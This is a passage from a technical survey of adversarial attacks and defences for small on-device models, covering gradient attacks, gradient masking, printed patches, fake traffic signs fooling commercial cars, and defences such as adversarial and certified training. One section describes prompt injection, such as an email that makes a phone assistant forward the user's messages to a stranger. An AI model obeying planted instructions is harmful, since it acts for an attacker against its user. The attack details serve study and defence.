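The attack raises or lowers every pixel by α, using the gradient ∇*L* to choose the direction that increases the loss. Clipping then keeps each pixel within *b* of its original value.

Suppose a tiny skin-check model looks at three pixels and calculates the score 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + *x*₃ − 0.5. It reports melanoma if the score is positive. The mole in the picture really is a melanoma, so the loss grows as the score falls, and the attacker should lower the first and third pixels and raise the second. With α = 0.04 and *b* = 0.1, two steps are enough:

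| | Pixel values | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30 | melanoma |
| After one step | 0.46, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.06 | melanoma |
| After two steps | 0.42, 0.28, 0.32 | −0.18 | harmless |

A third step would move each pixel 0.12 from its original value, so clipping would stop it at 0.10.

Real pictures have far more pixels, so each pixel needs to change much less. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If a linear model gives each number a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, changing them all by 8/255 in the harmful direction moves the score by about 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.1.

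The gradient of a neural network changes with the input, so the attacker has to recalculate it at every step, and often repeats the search from several random starting points. Twenty steps from each of five starting points take 100 forward and backward passes, which is little work for an ordinary computer and doesn't have to be done on the device.

### Inputs that fool more than one model

An input made to fool one model often fools another that does the same job, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar boundaries between their answers. This effect, called transfer, explains why the adversarial examples that Ren and colleagues made with their surrogates also fooled the original smile detector.

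Phone apps are convenient targets because many developers fine-tune the same public models. Huang and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which identifies the public model an app's developers fine-tuned, then builds a similar model to craft adversarial examples. It succeeded against 38 of 53 Android apps. Another attack used the Android version of an app to fool the iPhone version.

Models on phones usually come in a format that supports only forward passes. An attacker who has the model file can use tools such as REOM to convert it back into a form that provides gradients, much as Guyomard and colleagues did with SafetyCore.

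### Why rounding seems to protect a model

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested ten attacks on three image classifiers small enough for microcontrollers. One, the Square Attack, needs no gradients. It adds random coloured squares to a picture and keeps those that make the model's scores worse. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it cut the full-precision model's accuracy from 88.3% to 6.1%, but the 8-bit version's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 82.3%.

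When the researchers ran the attack on the full-precision model and gave the resulting pictures to the 8-bit model, the 8-bit model's accuracy dropped to 29.9%. It had looked strongly protected because attacking it directly had failed to find the pictures that could fool it.

Rounding turns a smooth function into a staircase. On the flat part of a step, a small change to the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. At the edge between two steps, the output jumps and the gradient is undefined. The quantized layer in the earlier example had steps of 0.02. Raising a value from 1.234 to 1.235 doesn't change the stored integer, so the estimated slope is 0. Raising it from 1.249 to 1.251 moves the restored value from 1.24 to 1.26, so the estimated slope is 10. Without rounding, the slope is 1.

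An attack that estimates the slope through small trial changes therefore gets no guidance or bad guidance. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for one of their classifiers and found that 70% of the values were zero at full precision and 88% at 8 bits. Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* describes it as giving a false sense of security, because an attacker can work out the changes on a smooth, full-precision surrogate instead.

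Adversarial examples do not always transfer to an 8-bit model, though. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, reduced the full-precision classifier's accuracy to 6.6%, but the 8-bit version still classified 78.4% of the same pictures correctly. AutoAttack, which made changes about twice as large, reduced accuracy to 7.1% on the full-precision model and 9.8% on the 8-bit one. Rounding can easily move a picture that barely crosses the boundary back to the correct side, so an attacker who wants an example to transfer should push it well past the boundary.

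Costa and Pinto argue that quantization also provides some real protection by moving the decision boundary further away from ordinary inputs. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final answers, fooled the 8-bit classifier as often as the full-precision one but made changes about seven times as large, which are easier for people to notice. However, rounding may also have made the attack's search less efficient, leading it to make larger changes than necessary.

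### Restoring the gradients with a surrogate

Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked 8-bit models for microcontrollers using gradients from full-precision surrogates, so they didn't need to calculate a gradient through the rounding. To train the surrogates, they sent 50,000 pictures to the target model and recorded only its final answers. The surrogates agreed with the target on 82–84% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers then ran PGD on the surrogates, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

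The resulting pictures cut the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 percentage points, from 85.3% to 38.0%. Among the comparison attacks that use a model's scores, the best cut it by 19.7 points. Sending the 50,000 pictures took half an hour on the fastest of three microcontroller boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest, and the attacker has to do this only once.

The attacker must have the device for a while, bypass its camera, feed digital images straight into the chip, and read the answer, for example from an output pin. The attacker also needs pictures similar to the training data, and the experiments used the training pictures themselves. The paper suggests that an attacker could later use what they learned to make a sticker that works on every device of the same type, but the experiments tested only digital changes.

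The comparison with other attacks is also rough, because Huckelberry and colleagues took those attacks' figures from Costa and Pinto, who used different limits on the size of the changes to each picture. Two attacks that use only the model's final answers reduced accuracy by 74.5 and 81.0 points, much more than the surrogate method did, but they need thousands of queries for every picture.

The attack by Huckelberry and colleagues reduced the full-precision model's accuracy by 44.6 points, almost as much as the 8-bit model's. Its surrogate therefore seems to exploit a weakness that both versions share, which rounding had hidden from the other attacks. Huckelberry and colleagues instead conclude that the attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware.

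The method did much less damage to a model that detects whether a person is in the picture, reducing its accuracy by 10 to 13 points. The researchers suggest that a model with two possible answers has a simpler decision boundary, which small changes are less likely to cross. Their surrogates for this task were also less accurate.

### The same weakness at every precision

A fairer test of quantization gives the attacker gradients for every version of a model. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, did this with EEGNet, a small network that works out from electrodes on the scalp which of four movements a person is imagining. They simulated the 8-bit rounding in a form that still provides usable gradients, and attacked each version with PGD:

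| Version of EEGNet | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 8-bit, rounded after training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8-bit, trained with simulated rounding | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |

The attack reduced all five versions to about 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing. The last version lost only 2 points because it was already little better than guessing before the attack. Reporting only the loss of accuracy would make this useless model look the most robust.

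Adversarial inputs made for the full-precision model were 99.4% as effective against the 8-bit model as inputs made for that model directly, and 96.3% as effective against the model with half its weights pruned. Pruning made attacks slightly harder to transfer but left the model no safer from direct attack. On a Jetson Orin Nano board, the 8-bit models gave the same answers as their simulated versions 95–98% of the time, so the simulation predicted the real device's behavior well.

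Rehman and Shafique tested only two small networks on one set of brain recordings and altered the digital signal after preprocessing. An attacker would find it much harder to produce such precise changes through electrodes on someone's head.

### Random damage is a different test

Compression sometimes helps a model handle images with ordinary damage. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) compressed three image classifiers in 15 ways and tested them on images with 15 kinds of natural damage, such as blur, fog and noise. On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 45 compressed models made no more errors than the originals.

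Pruning reduced the errors by 12% on average, while simple 8-bit quantization increased them by 5.5%. One form of 8-bit quantization that simulates rounding during training increased them by 42%, but combining this training with either pruning or grouping similar weights avoided that increase.

Some of the benefit may come from the extra round of training that the pruned models went through. Their average accuracy on undamaged pictures also rose, from 85.2% to 88.2%, and a model that makes fewer errors in general will usually make fewer on foggy pictures too.

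These findings are compatible with AERIAL's because fog and noise, unlike an attack, are not chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, random changes moved the score by less than 0.1, while chosen changes of the same size moved it by 4.8. Compression could make the model better at handling random changes but barely reduce the effect of chosen ones. A manufacturer therefore can't treat a good result on damaged pictures as evidence that the model resists attack.

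### Printed patches

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could set the exact value of every pixel, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. Huang and colleagues point out that a phone's user normally decides what to photograph, so an attacker has to get the altered input in front of the user's camera or distribute a modified app. A filter such as SafetyCore is one of the easier targets, because the attacker can send it a picture.

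A printed patch avoids some of these problems. The attacker changes a small area as strongly as necessary, prints the result and sticks it on an object. To make the patch survive changes in view, attackers optimise it over many random versions of the scene:

maximise the average of *L*(*t*(*x* + patch), *y*) over random transformations *t*

A transformation might rotate, shrink, tilt or darken the picture. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared adversarial patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes and found that those made without such transformations almost never worked outside the original view.

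Yuan and Zhang also printed patches, stuck them on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 300 pictures of each. They had full access to the classifier when they made the patches. The table shows how often the classifier gave the answer the attacker wanted:

| Distance | Less than 15° from the front | 15–45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
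| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no result |

The patch's success rate fell sharply beyond 3 metres. The effect of angle was less regular. When seen from a steep angle, the patch failed at close range but not between 1 and 3 metres. Many researchers test patches by pasting them digitally into photographs. For steep, close views, that method predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the real patch almost never worked.

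Results from other physical tests vary just as much. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a success rate of almost 80% for printed patterns along the edges of traffic signs when the attacker has full access to the model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from right beside the patch to 9 metres away. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), studies often present isolated successes, which do not show how often a patch fails.

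### Tests on commercial cars

Traffic signs are the most common target for physical attacks. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, but attacks that work on one car may not work on others.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. Each attack used stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed limit sign from the car. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using public AI models as surrogates and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, with three drives for each.

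In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved the stop sign on the same car, the attack succeeded on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Part of the explanation is that three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they still remembered it a minute after it had disappeared, and forgot it only after driving past its position. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments and an attack works at each with probability *p*:

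chance of hiding a sign = *p*ᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

With *p* = 50% and five moments, the chance of hiding a sign is 3.1% and the chance of faking one is 96.9%. These figures are correct only if the moments are independent. But a sticker that works at 20 metres will probably work at 19 metres too, so the gap between the two chances is likely to be smaller.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks, because the one car without memory resisted every attack and the car fooled by two of them had it. The attacks probably also failed in part because they transferred poorly from the public models to the cars' unknown software.

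Later work supports the idea that fake signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or a logo to people but that a car recognizes as a traffic sign. They drove two commercial cars past the posters, ten times for each sign and position, and cleared the cars' memory between drives. The cars displayed the fake sign in 97% of the drives. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign.

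The researchers also filmed the posters from up to 30 metres away and ran the video through public detection models. A fake stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. A fake speed limit of 5 km/h succeeded in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions.

| Goal | Success on researchers' models | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real sign (Wang and colleagues) | 51.6%, in the original papers | 6.67%, on four cars |
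| Show a fake sign (Ma and colleagues) | 83.3% of video frames | 97% of drives, on two cars |

A laboratory score can therefore be far too high or somewhat too low. The rates in the second row also measure different things, because a car that stores the signs it detects can display the wrong one during a drive after misreading only a few frames. To find out how vulnerable a product is, its maker has to test the whole system, including how it uses the model's outputs over time.

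Even the successful tests measured only what appeared on the cars' displays. Ma and colleagues used a simulator to study the effect on driving, and their fake stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs.

### Draining the battery or causing delays

An attacker may want to slow a device down or drain its battery, even if its answers stay correct. Many accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and ReLU produces many zeros. Huang and colleagues describe sponge poisoning, an attack that tampers with the training data so that the finished model produces fewer zeros. The model remains as accurate but takes longer to run and uses more energy. The attack has little effect on chips that don't skip zeros, because they perform the same number of multiplications either way.

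A simple image classifier on a microcontroller does about the same amount of work for every picture, so a single picture can do little to slow it down. Devices are more vulnerable to slowdowns and battery drain when the amount of work depends on the input. A language model needs a forward pass for every token it generates, so a message that leads to a 2,000-token reply instead of a 20-token one makes it do about 100 times as much work on the reply. Some cameras keep their main model switched off until a small detector notices movement, and an attacker could drain the battery by setting off the detector all day.

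### Instructions hidden in text and scenes

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of tokens. Nothing in that stream reliably separates an instruction from text that only looks like one, which makes possible an attack called prompt injection. For example, if a user asks a phone assistant to summarise an email that contains an order to forward the user's last ten messages to a stranger, the assistant may forward them.

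An attacker can give the model instructions in plain language, without needing gradients or a copy of the model. They might hide the instructions from the user with white text on a white background, or put them in a web page, a calendar invitation or a file description. A model that also understands images can read instructions from a poster or a label, so camera glasses could pick them up as the wearer looks around. An attacker who has a copy of the model can also use gradients to find a string of characters or a pattern of pixels that has the same effect but looks meaningless to people.

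A cloud provider might watch for suspicious requests, but no provider can do so when the model runs on the phone. Quantization is unlikely to protect the model, since a compressed model that can still follow its user's instructions can also follow an attacker's. The possible harm depends mostly on what the assistant has permission to do. One that can only display a summary might mislead its user, while one that can send messages, open doors or make payments could carry out the attacker's instructions before the user notices.

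## Defending small models against adversarial inputs

Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on adversarial examples, is the standard way to make an image classifier harder to fool. The extra training happens before the model ships, so the model runs at its usual speed on the device. However, the method reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and small models tend to gain less from it than large ones. Developers can also prove that small changes to an input won't change certain answers, add checks around the model, or give each device a slightly different model.

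### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ *b* ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the previous section. Solving it exactly is impractical for a real network, so developers approximate it with an attack such as PGD:

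1. Take a batch of training pictures with their correct answers.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to find a harmful change to each picture.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered pictures, often together with the loss on the originals.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.
5. Make new adversarial examples for the next batch, because the model has changed.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, used 40 attack steps and both losses, so each image needed 42 forward and 42 backward passes per adversarial epoch, compared with one of each in ordinary training. They limited the total by training for ten normal epochs and only five adversarial ones, but this still required 220 passes of each kind per image, compared with 10 for the normal epochs alone.

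RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. The table shows three networks that one team trained the same way, using extra computer-generated images. The attacks could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the two larger networks in a snapshot of the leaderboard from March 2026.

| Network | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
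|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | about 267 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | about 36 million | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| PreActResNet-18 | about 11 million | 87.4% | 58.5% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that an even larger network, WideResNet-94-16, ranks first. A microcontroller with 1 MB of flash memory can hold at most about a million 8-bit weights, so even the smallest network in the table is more than ten times too big for it.

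Ordinary training gives up to 97% accuracy on the same photographs, so these models lose roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. One reason is that an adversarially trained model has to ignore details that help it classify ordinary pictures but that an attacker can easily reverse. The loss depends on the method, since another WideResNet-28-10 in the snapshot is 93.7% accurate normally and 63.9% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, warns that leaderboard averages mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier.

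In experiments cited by *GRAPE* (2026), shrinking the last part of a network made it more robust. But *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found training images that large models could learn to classify robustly and smaller ones could not, even with the same training. This is a problem for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The large model's confidence may depend on features that the small one cannot represent, in which case the small one learns accidental patterns. Instead of using distillation, developers can prune a large robust model, or start with a small one and add neurons during adversarial training, as GRAPE does.

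### Pruning and faulty weights

Dangarikar and Merkel tested whether adversarial training still protects a network after pruning and hardware damage. They trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, then pruned and retrained the network. To imitate failing memory cells, they set a random share of the remaining weights to zero. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

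| Weights pruned | No faults, under PGD attack | 40% faults, no attack | 40% faults, under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| 40% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 81.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 72.4% | 54.8% |

Pruning hardly reduced robustness when there were no faults. Adversarial training, however, made the network more sensitive to faults. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures began to fall at lower fault rates than a normally trained network's, and the gap became clear after 20% of the weights had failed. The researchers suggest that damaged weights push the decision boundary back towards the data, but they did not test this explanation.

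The apparent advantage of moderate pruning may be due to chance. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the standard deviation for the unpruned network with 40% faults was 31 percentage points. MNIST is also an easy task. The faults were simulated and random, and an attacker who chooses which bits to flip can do far more damage with far fewer changes.

### Proving that an answer will not change

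Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack may find a harmful change to the input that PGD missed. Certified robustness requires a proof that no change within the allowed size alters the model's answer on a given input.

The proof is easy for the three-pixel skin-check model in the previous section, which has weights of 2, −3 and 1. If each pixel changes by at most *b*, the score can fall by at most 6*b*. The original score was 0.30, so an attacker who changes each pixel by less than 0.05 cannot make the model classify this melanoma as a harmless mole.

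Interval bound propagation extends this idea to networks with many layers. It calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could have, given the ranges in the layer before. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the correct answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer. The calculation takes about as much work as two forward passes, one for the middle of each range and one for its width.

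The method ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors add up over the layers until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. More precise verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, need much more computation.

Developers therefore use bounds mainly to train and test models on their own computers. Certified training reduces an estimate of the highest loss that any permitted change to an input could cause, whereas adversarial training reduces the loss from the changes that an attack found. The finished model needs one forward pass to classify each input. Its certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no permitted change would alter the classification. Each new picture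 from the device's camera would need its own proof.

### Certified training for compressed models

A proof that a full-precision model is robust doesn't cover its compressed version. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents CACTUS, which trains the two versions together. For each batch, it calculates the loss of the full network and of a pruned version, then adjusts their shared weights to reduce both losses.

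Rounding has no useful gradient, so for quantization CACTUS searches for the most harmful change to the weights within a limit η. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a quantization step. If η is at least that large, the rounded weights are among the candidates, so the worst candidate's loss is at least as high as the rounded model's. However, the search only approximates the worst candidate, so the loss it finds is not guaranteed to be that high.

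The table compares CACTUS with SABR, a certified training method that does not account for compression. Both used a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Largest change per pixel | Method | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2%, 62.8% | 68.3%, 17.9% |
| 2/255 | CACTUS | 75.8%, 60.7% | 71.2%, 58.3% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4%, 35.1% | 42.2%, 1.1% |
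| 8/255 | CACTUS | 51.3%, 32.7% | 49.4%, 28.8% |

Removing 70% of the weights did less harm. CACTUS then had a certified accuracy of 30–32% at 8/255, 0.7 to 8 points higher than SABR's, depending on the pruning method. Training CACTUS for quantization took 365 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 296 for SABR. Xu and Singh also tested changes of up to 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

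The table probably exaggerates the benefit of CACTUS. Storing a model's numbers as 16-bit floating-point values normally changes very little, but it reduced SABR's ordinary accuracy by 7 points at 8/255, so the rounding in these tests may have been unusually coarse. On a larger network, ResNet-18, the 8-bit SABR model had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 2/255, compared with 44.8% for CACTUS.

Certifying a model against changes of 8/255 also greatly reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The 8-bit CACTUS model misclassifies half of them. None of these budgets covers a printed patch, which changes a few pixels by much more.

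### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing can produce a certificate for each new input without analysing the network's layers. The device makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. A small change to the input hardly affects the result, because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap heavily. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*, no change shorter than *R* can alter that answer:

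*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The device has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so it needs many copies to certify a large *R*.

The table shows the best case, in which the model gives every copy the same answer, for σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence. The third column assumes the change is spread evenly over a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and the last assumes a camera runs its model 30 times a second.

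| Forward passes per picture | Certified length *R* | Change per pixel value | Time on the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 1.7/255 | 3.3 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.8/255 | 33 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 4.4/255 | 56 minutes |

A phone app that checks one photograph of a mole might have time for 100 passes through the model, but a camera that has to react to every frame does not. The developer must also train the model on noisy pictures, or it will misclassify too many of the noisy copies.

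### Filters, detectors and adaptive tests

An input filter tries to remove harmful changes before the model sees the picture, for example by blurring it or saving it as a JPEG. A detector looks for signs of tampering and rejects suspicious pictures. Both can stop an attacker who is unaware of them, but an attacker who knows about them can include them in the search:

maximise *L*(*f*(*g*(*x* + δ)), *y*) − λ × *D*(*x* + δ)

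Here *g* is the filter, *D* is the detector's suspicion score, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. If the filter has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. Anyone who has taken the device apart can usually find out which filter and detector it uses.

Detectors also raise false alarms. One that wrongly rejects 0.1% of ordinary pictures would reject 108 an hour from the camera in the earlier example.

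Some defences make random changes to the input or the network so the attacker can't predict the exact result. The attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many random versions, or by trying again. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a network with random layers against an attacker who had an identical copy. The network resisted at most 5.2% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt, and 0.8% when the attacker had ten.

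In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the whole defence and designs an attack specifically against it. If the defence is random, the test should at least average over the randomness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) did this with 20 random versions per step, and reported 76.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. This is higher than the scores in the RobustBench table, but it comes from a standard attack for random defences. An attack designed for this particular method might lower the accuracy.

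Automatic checks can catch some misleading results. *Auto-ART* describes a test that recognised 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking, the effect that made 8-bit models look safer than they were. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report how defences perform against attackers who adapt to them, and how much of the device's resources the defences use.

### Checks around the model

The rest of the system can limit the harm when an attacker fools the model. A second source of information, such as another sensor or a stored map, helps if the same trick is unlikely to affect both sources. For example, a sticker on a stop sign doesn't change the sign's position on a stored map, and a pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera may not hide them from radar. An extra sensor needs power, and the maker has to decide what the device should do when the sources conflict.

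A device can also wait until several frames agree. Suppose a car accepts a sign only if it recognises it in at least four of five frames, and an attack works in each frame with a probability of 50%:

| Rule | Chance of faking a sign | Chance of hiding a real sign |
|---|---|---|
| One frame is enough | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Four of five frames must agree | 18.8% | 81.3% |

The stricter rule makes signs harder to fake but much easier to hide, so the maker has to decide which mistake is more dangerous. It also does little against a strong attack. Ma and colleagues' fake signs fooled researchers' models in 83.3% of frames, and at that rate the stricter rule would still accept a fake 80% of the time. The 80% is a rough estimate because, as in the earlier example, it treats the frames as independent.

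Coarser outputs, such as a diagnosis without a score, give attackers less guidance. But attackers can still use the final answers. Huckelberry and colleagues trained their surrogates on 50,000 of them.

Collecting those answers would have taken almost five weeks instead of half an hour if the device had been limited to one query a minute. Such a limit is impractical for a camera that has to classify 30 frames a second, and an attacker who controls the software can remove it unless the trusted execution environment counts the queries. Limits also offer less protection against attacks that need few queries. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, cite GenDroid, which fooled Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, 99.1% of the time with an average of 77 queries.

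When checks disagree or the model is unsure, the device needs a safe fallback. The skin-check app could recommend a doctor's appointment instead of calling the mole harmless, and a phone assistant could ask its user before sending a message. The right fallback is less obvious for a moving car, because sudden braking can cause a crash. An attacker may also trigger the fallback to make the device useless. Oesch and colleagues therefore recommend testing fallback rules in realistic failures and attacks, rather than judging them only by how accurately they detect a problem.

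### Different models on different devices

A model stolen from one device helps an attacker fool every device that runs an identical copy. Two October 2026 papers by overlapping teams present methods meant to prevent this by giving each device a slightly different model without retraining.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues present VeilNN, which adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, changes the weights slightly at random, and splits, merges or inserts layers. Adversarial examples made on one device fooled models on other devices 45.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% for examples made with the original model. The changes reduced ordinary accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average.

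*Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents BMO, which changes the direction of each neuron's weights but keeps their overall length. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). If BMO adds 0.1 of noise to the larger number, the direction becomes (0.6, 0.9), and scaling back to length 5 gives weights of about (2.77, 4.16). On average, 68.7% of attacks failed against the altered models, and accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by about 1 percentage point. When the attacker had the original model, at most 46.0% of attacks failed, even with the strongest noise.

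VeilNN's average of 49.2% failed attacks is lower than BMO's, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the VeilNN tests count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker, while the BMO tests require the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. The BMO tests also covered 16-bit versions, which gave slightly weaker protection at moderate noise, but many edge devices use 8-bit integers.

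Both papers report that adversarial training stopped none of the attacks made on an identical copy of the model, but that result doesn't apply to adversarial training in general. Attackers in RobustBench also have full access to the model, and the networks in the earlier table still classified 58–66% of the attacked pictures correctly. The difference probably comes from the models, the training and the size of the changes to the pictures.

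It is still unclear how quickly the protection weakens as an attacker captures more devices. If each device has the original weights plus independent noise, averaging 25 copies reduces the noise to a fifth and brings the attacker close to the original model. BMO acknowledges this risk and treats an attacker with the original model as the worst case. VeilNN's changes to the layers make the copies harder to average, but an attacker could still look for one input that fools all the captured models. Such an input is likely to fool models on other devices too.

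The main results cover an attacker with one captured device and an attacker with the original model, but not the cases in between. Oesch and colleagues propose measuring the attacker's success on unseen devices for each number of captured devices. They also note that the maker has to test and update every version, and that using different models doesn't help if all the devices share a password or a software flaw.

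### A review that found no defences

Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025 on protecting on-device models. Ten were earlier surveys. Of the other 61, 17 presented attacks and 44 presented defences. Six of the attack papers (35%) were mainly about adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers were. About two thirds of the defences protected the model against theft.

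This gap is partly due to how the team chose and sorted the papers. A paper had to contain one of five phrases, such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML". Many papers on robustness use other terms, such as "resource-constrained", or don't mention devices at all. The search for attacks included "adversarial", but the search for defences listed terms such as "trusted execution" and "obfuscation" and left out "robustness", "adversarial training" and "certified". The attack search could still have found some of the missing defences, since the team combined both sets of results before sorting them.

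The team also put each paper into a single category, so they list FakeNN only under model theft, although they describe it as protecting against adversarial attacks too. The zero therefore doesn't mean defences are missing. The comparison in *VanillaBench* included 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench alone. Researchers developed most of these defences without a particular device in mind, and even the work on compressed models often doesn't include tests on the devices themselves. Xu and Singh ran all their CACTUS experiments on a data-centre graphics card, and Dangarikar and Merkel simulated their hardware faults in software.

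## Computing explanations on a small device

When the skin-check app reports a melanoma, it can also show an attribution, a heat map of the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the answer. Some maps need almost no computation beyond the forward pass that produced the diagnosis. Others need gradients, which most device software cannot compute, or hundreds of extra forward passes. A map can also look convincing without reflecting what the model computed, so developers have to test whether it is faithful to the model as well as whether it helps users.

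### Maps from the last layers

The convolutional layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where a certain pattern appears. Many compact networks then average each feature map to a single number and multiply these numbers by learned weights to get a score for each diagnosis. A class activation map (CAM) uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

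CAM(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the value of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and *w*ₖ is that map's weight for the diagnosis. Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights 2 and −1. Where their values are 3 and 1, the CAM is 5, so that part of the picture supports the diagnosis. Where their values are 0 and 4, the CAM is −4, so that part counts against the diagnosis.

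A class activation map (CAM) reuses the feature maps from the forward pass that the device has already made. With 576 feature maps of 7 × 7 values, it takes 28,224 extra multiplications, which is very few for a neural network. The result is coarse, because each of the 49 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture. The method also works only for networks that average their feature maps immediately before the final layer.

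Grad-CAM avoids this restriction by replacing the weights with gradients. It needs one forward pass, and a backward pass from the diagnosis score *y* to the last convolutional layer:

αₖ = average of ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) over all positions

Grad-CAM(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

On a network that supports CAM, CAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map, except that the scale differs and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

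### Integrated gradients

A gradient computed only at the input can give a misleading explanation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* is responsible for the whole output.

Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a black picture, to the real input *x*:

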